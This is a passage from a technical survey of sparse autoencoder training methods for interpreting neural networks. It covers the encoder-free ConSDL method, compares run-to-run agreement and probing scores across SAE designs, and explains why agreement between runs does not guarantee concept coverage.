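Training runs can also be linked in sequence. The method in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the latents that contribute most to the language model's predictions and freezes their encoder vectors for the next run. According to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, only 197 of about 65,000 latents persisted through the cycles of training and selection. These latents may be very reproducible, but they cannot represent more than 197 concepts with a separate latent for each.

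### Replacing the encoder

Choi and colleagues suspect that the amortisation gap, the error in the encoder's quick estimates, distorts the dictionary during training and so drives runs apart. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each input x, it searches for the non-negative activations z that minimise

½‖x − Dz − d‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The search takes 30 small steps. ConSDL then recalculates the strengths of the active latents without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. It updates the dictionary while holding these activations fixed. An extra term penalises latents that fire together and point in similar directions.

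Choi and colleagues first built 16 artificial datasets in 768 dimensions, with 3,072 to 12,288 true features. Feature frequencies were equal in some datasets and very unequal in others. ConSDL's average cosine with the true features was at least 0.92 in every dataset. TopK reached 0.98 with 3,072 equally common features but only 0.18 with 12,288, which is about chance level.

Choi and colleagues then trained dictionaries of three widths and three sparsity levels on CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, with three seeds each. The seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes this a harder test than most. Averaged over all settings, matched decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.84 for ConSDL and 0.73 for TopK, and the activations of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78 for ConSDL and 0.69 for TopK. Part of ConSDL's lead may come from tuning, since they chose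 its sparsity penalty partly for high agreement, and TopK has no such penalty. On Pythia, ConSDL beat the best other method by only about 1% on activations and was slightly behind on decoder vectors.

They also measured how well a dictionary's latents detect 1,808 labelled image classes, including objects, scenes, foods, textures and facial emotions. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a latent is more active on images of the class than on others. The table shows the results for CLIP with 12,288 latents, about 128 of them active. The probing scores are averages over the six image collections, with the standard deviation across the three seeds:

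| Design | Average decoder cosine between runs | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.00 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.53 ± 0.00 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.45 ± 0.00 | 0.52 ± 0.00 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.46 ± 0.00 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.49 ± 0.01 | 0.57 ± 0.00 |
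| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.00 |

MP-SAE picks latents one at a time, choosing each one to explain what the previous ones left over. iSAE allows negative activations and pushes the decoder towards a stronger form of the spark condition, so that different sparse codes give clearly different vectors.

ConSDL has the highest agreement and the best single-latent score here, but it leaves 8% of the variance unexplained, twice as much as TopK. On the other three models, its probing scores were about the same as TopK's or slightly lower. With one latent, ConSDL scored 0.44 to TopK's 0.43 on DINOv2, 0.73 to 0.72 on Pythia, and 0.74 to 0.75 on GPT-2. With five latents, the scores were 0.50 to 0.53, 0.78 to 0.80, and 0.79 to 0.80. The language models' scores are AUROCs over 113 tasks. Scores differed by at most 0.01 between seeds.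 The large gain in agreement therefore did not consistently improve concept detection.

The Matryoshka runs' probing scores vary as little across seeds as ConSDL's, even though the runs have an average cosine of only 0.27. As with Chanin's 113 datasets, a small spread in scores does not mean that the runs detect the same concepts.

ConSDL's latents are also more specific. On CLIP, one latent of the ReLU SAE responds to beer in general, while five ConSDL latents with similar directions respond to details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. This would improve coverage of a concept list that includes "bottle neck", but if the list includes only "beer", there might be no single latent that matches it in any run.

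For the widest dictionaries on Pythia, ConSDL took about 10 times as long as TopK to train on each token and about 22 times as long to process each token after training. Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

### Why agreement is not coverage

In the earlier example of 100 concepts, every run finds 60 and has an even chance of finding each of 20 others. A method that makes runs agree perfectly could do so in several ways:

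| Effect on the 20 uncertain concepts | Coverage | Disagreements between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70% on average | 10 on average |
| every run finds all 20 | 80% | 0 |
| every run finds the same ten | 70% | 0 |
| no run finds any | 60% | 0 |

A training method that makes runs agree perfectly can raise coverage, lower it or leave it unchanged. Runs agree about a concept when all of them find it or when none do, and only the first case helps someone looking for it.

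Reusing one seed has the effect shown in the third row. If the data and settings are also the same, each run reproduces the first dictionary, including its gaps, so pooling the runs adds nothing. When the data or settings differ, a shared seed can still raise agreement, which is the concern with Gemma Scope. Starting every run from the same cluster centres could also raise agreement.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, some runs agree with each other without finding the true features. In nine of the 16 datasets, all with unequal feature frequencies, the decoder vectors of two MP-SAE runs had an average cosine of 0.50 to 0.64 with each other but only 0.18 to 0.25 with the true features. The value expected by chance is about 0.15. One possible reason is that most latents point partly in a direction common to much of the data. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.71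 with such a direction, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The activations of the matched latents hardly correlated (0.02 to 0.12), so comparing when latents fire would have revealed the problem.

Duplicates can also raise agreement. When Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL on CLIP without the term that separates similar latents, the average cosine between runs rose from 0.78 to 0.85. But about 5,600 of the 12,288 latents were then duplicates, compared with one in the full version, so far fewer distinct latents were left to cover a list of concepts. Removing the duplicates brought the average back to 0.78.

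iSAE shows that the two can also come apart on a real model. On CLIP, its runs agree more than TopK's do, but its best single latents detect the labelled classes about half as well. The probing method probably exaggerates this gap, because it ignores the sign of the activation and so merges the two opposite patterns that an iSAE latent can represent. With five latents per class, the gap nearly closes.

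Across all the artificial datasets and designs, agreement and recovery still rise together, with a correlation of 0.90 for decoder vectors and 0.99 for activations. Choi and colleagues treat agreement as a complementary measure and acknowledge that it does not prove recovery. Much of the correlation may arise because some datasets are easy or hard for every design, so the correlation is weaker evidence about which of two designs covers more concepts on the same activations.
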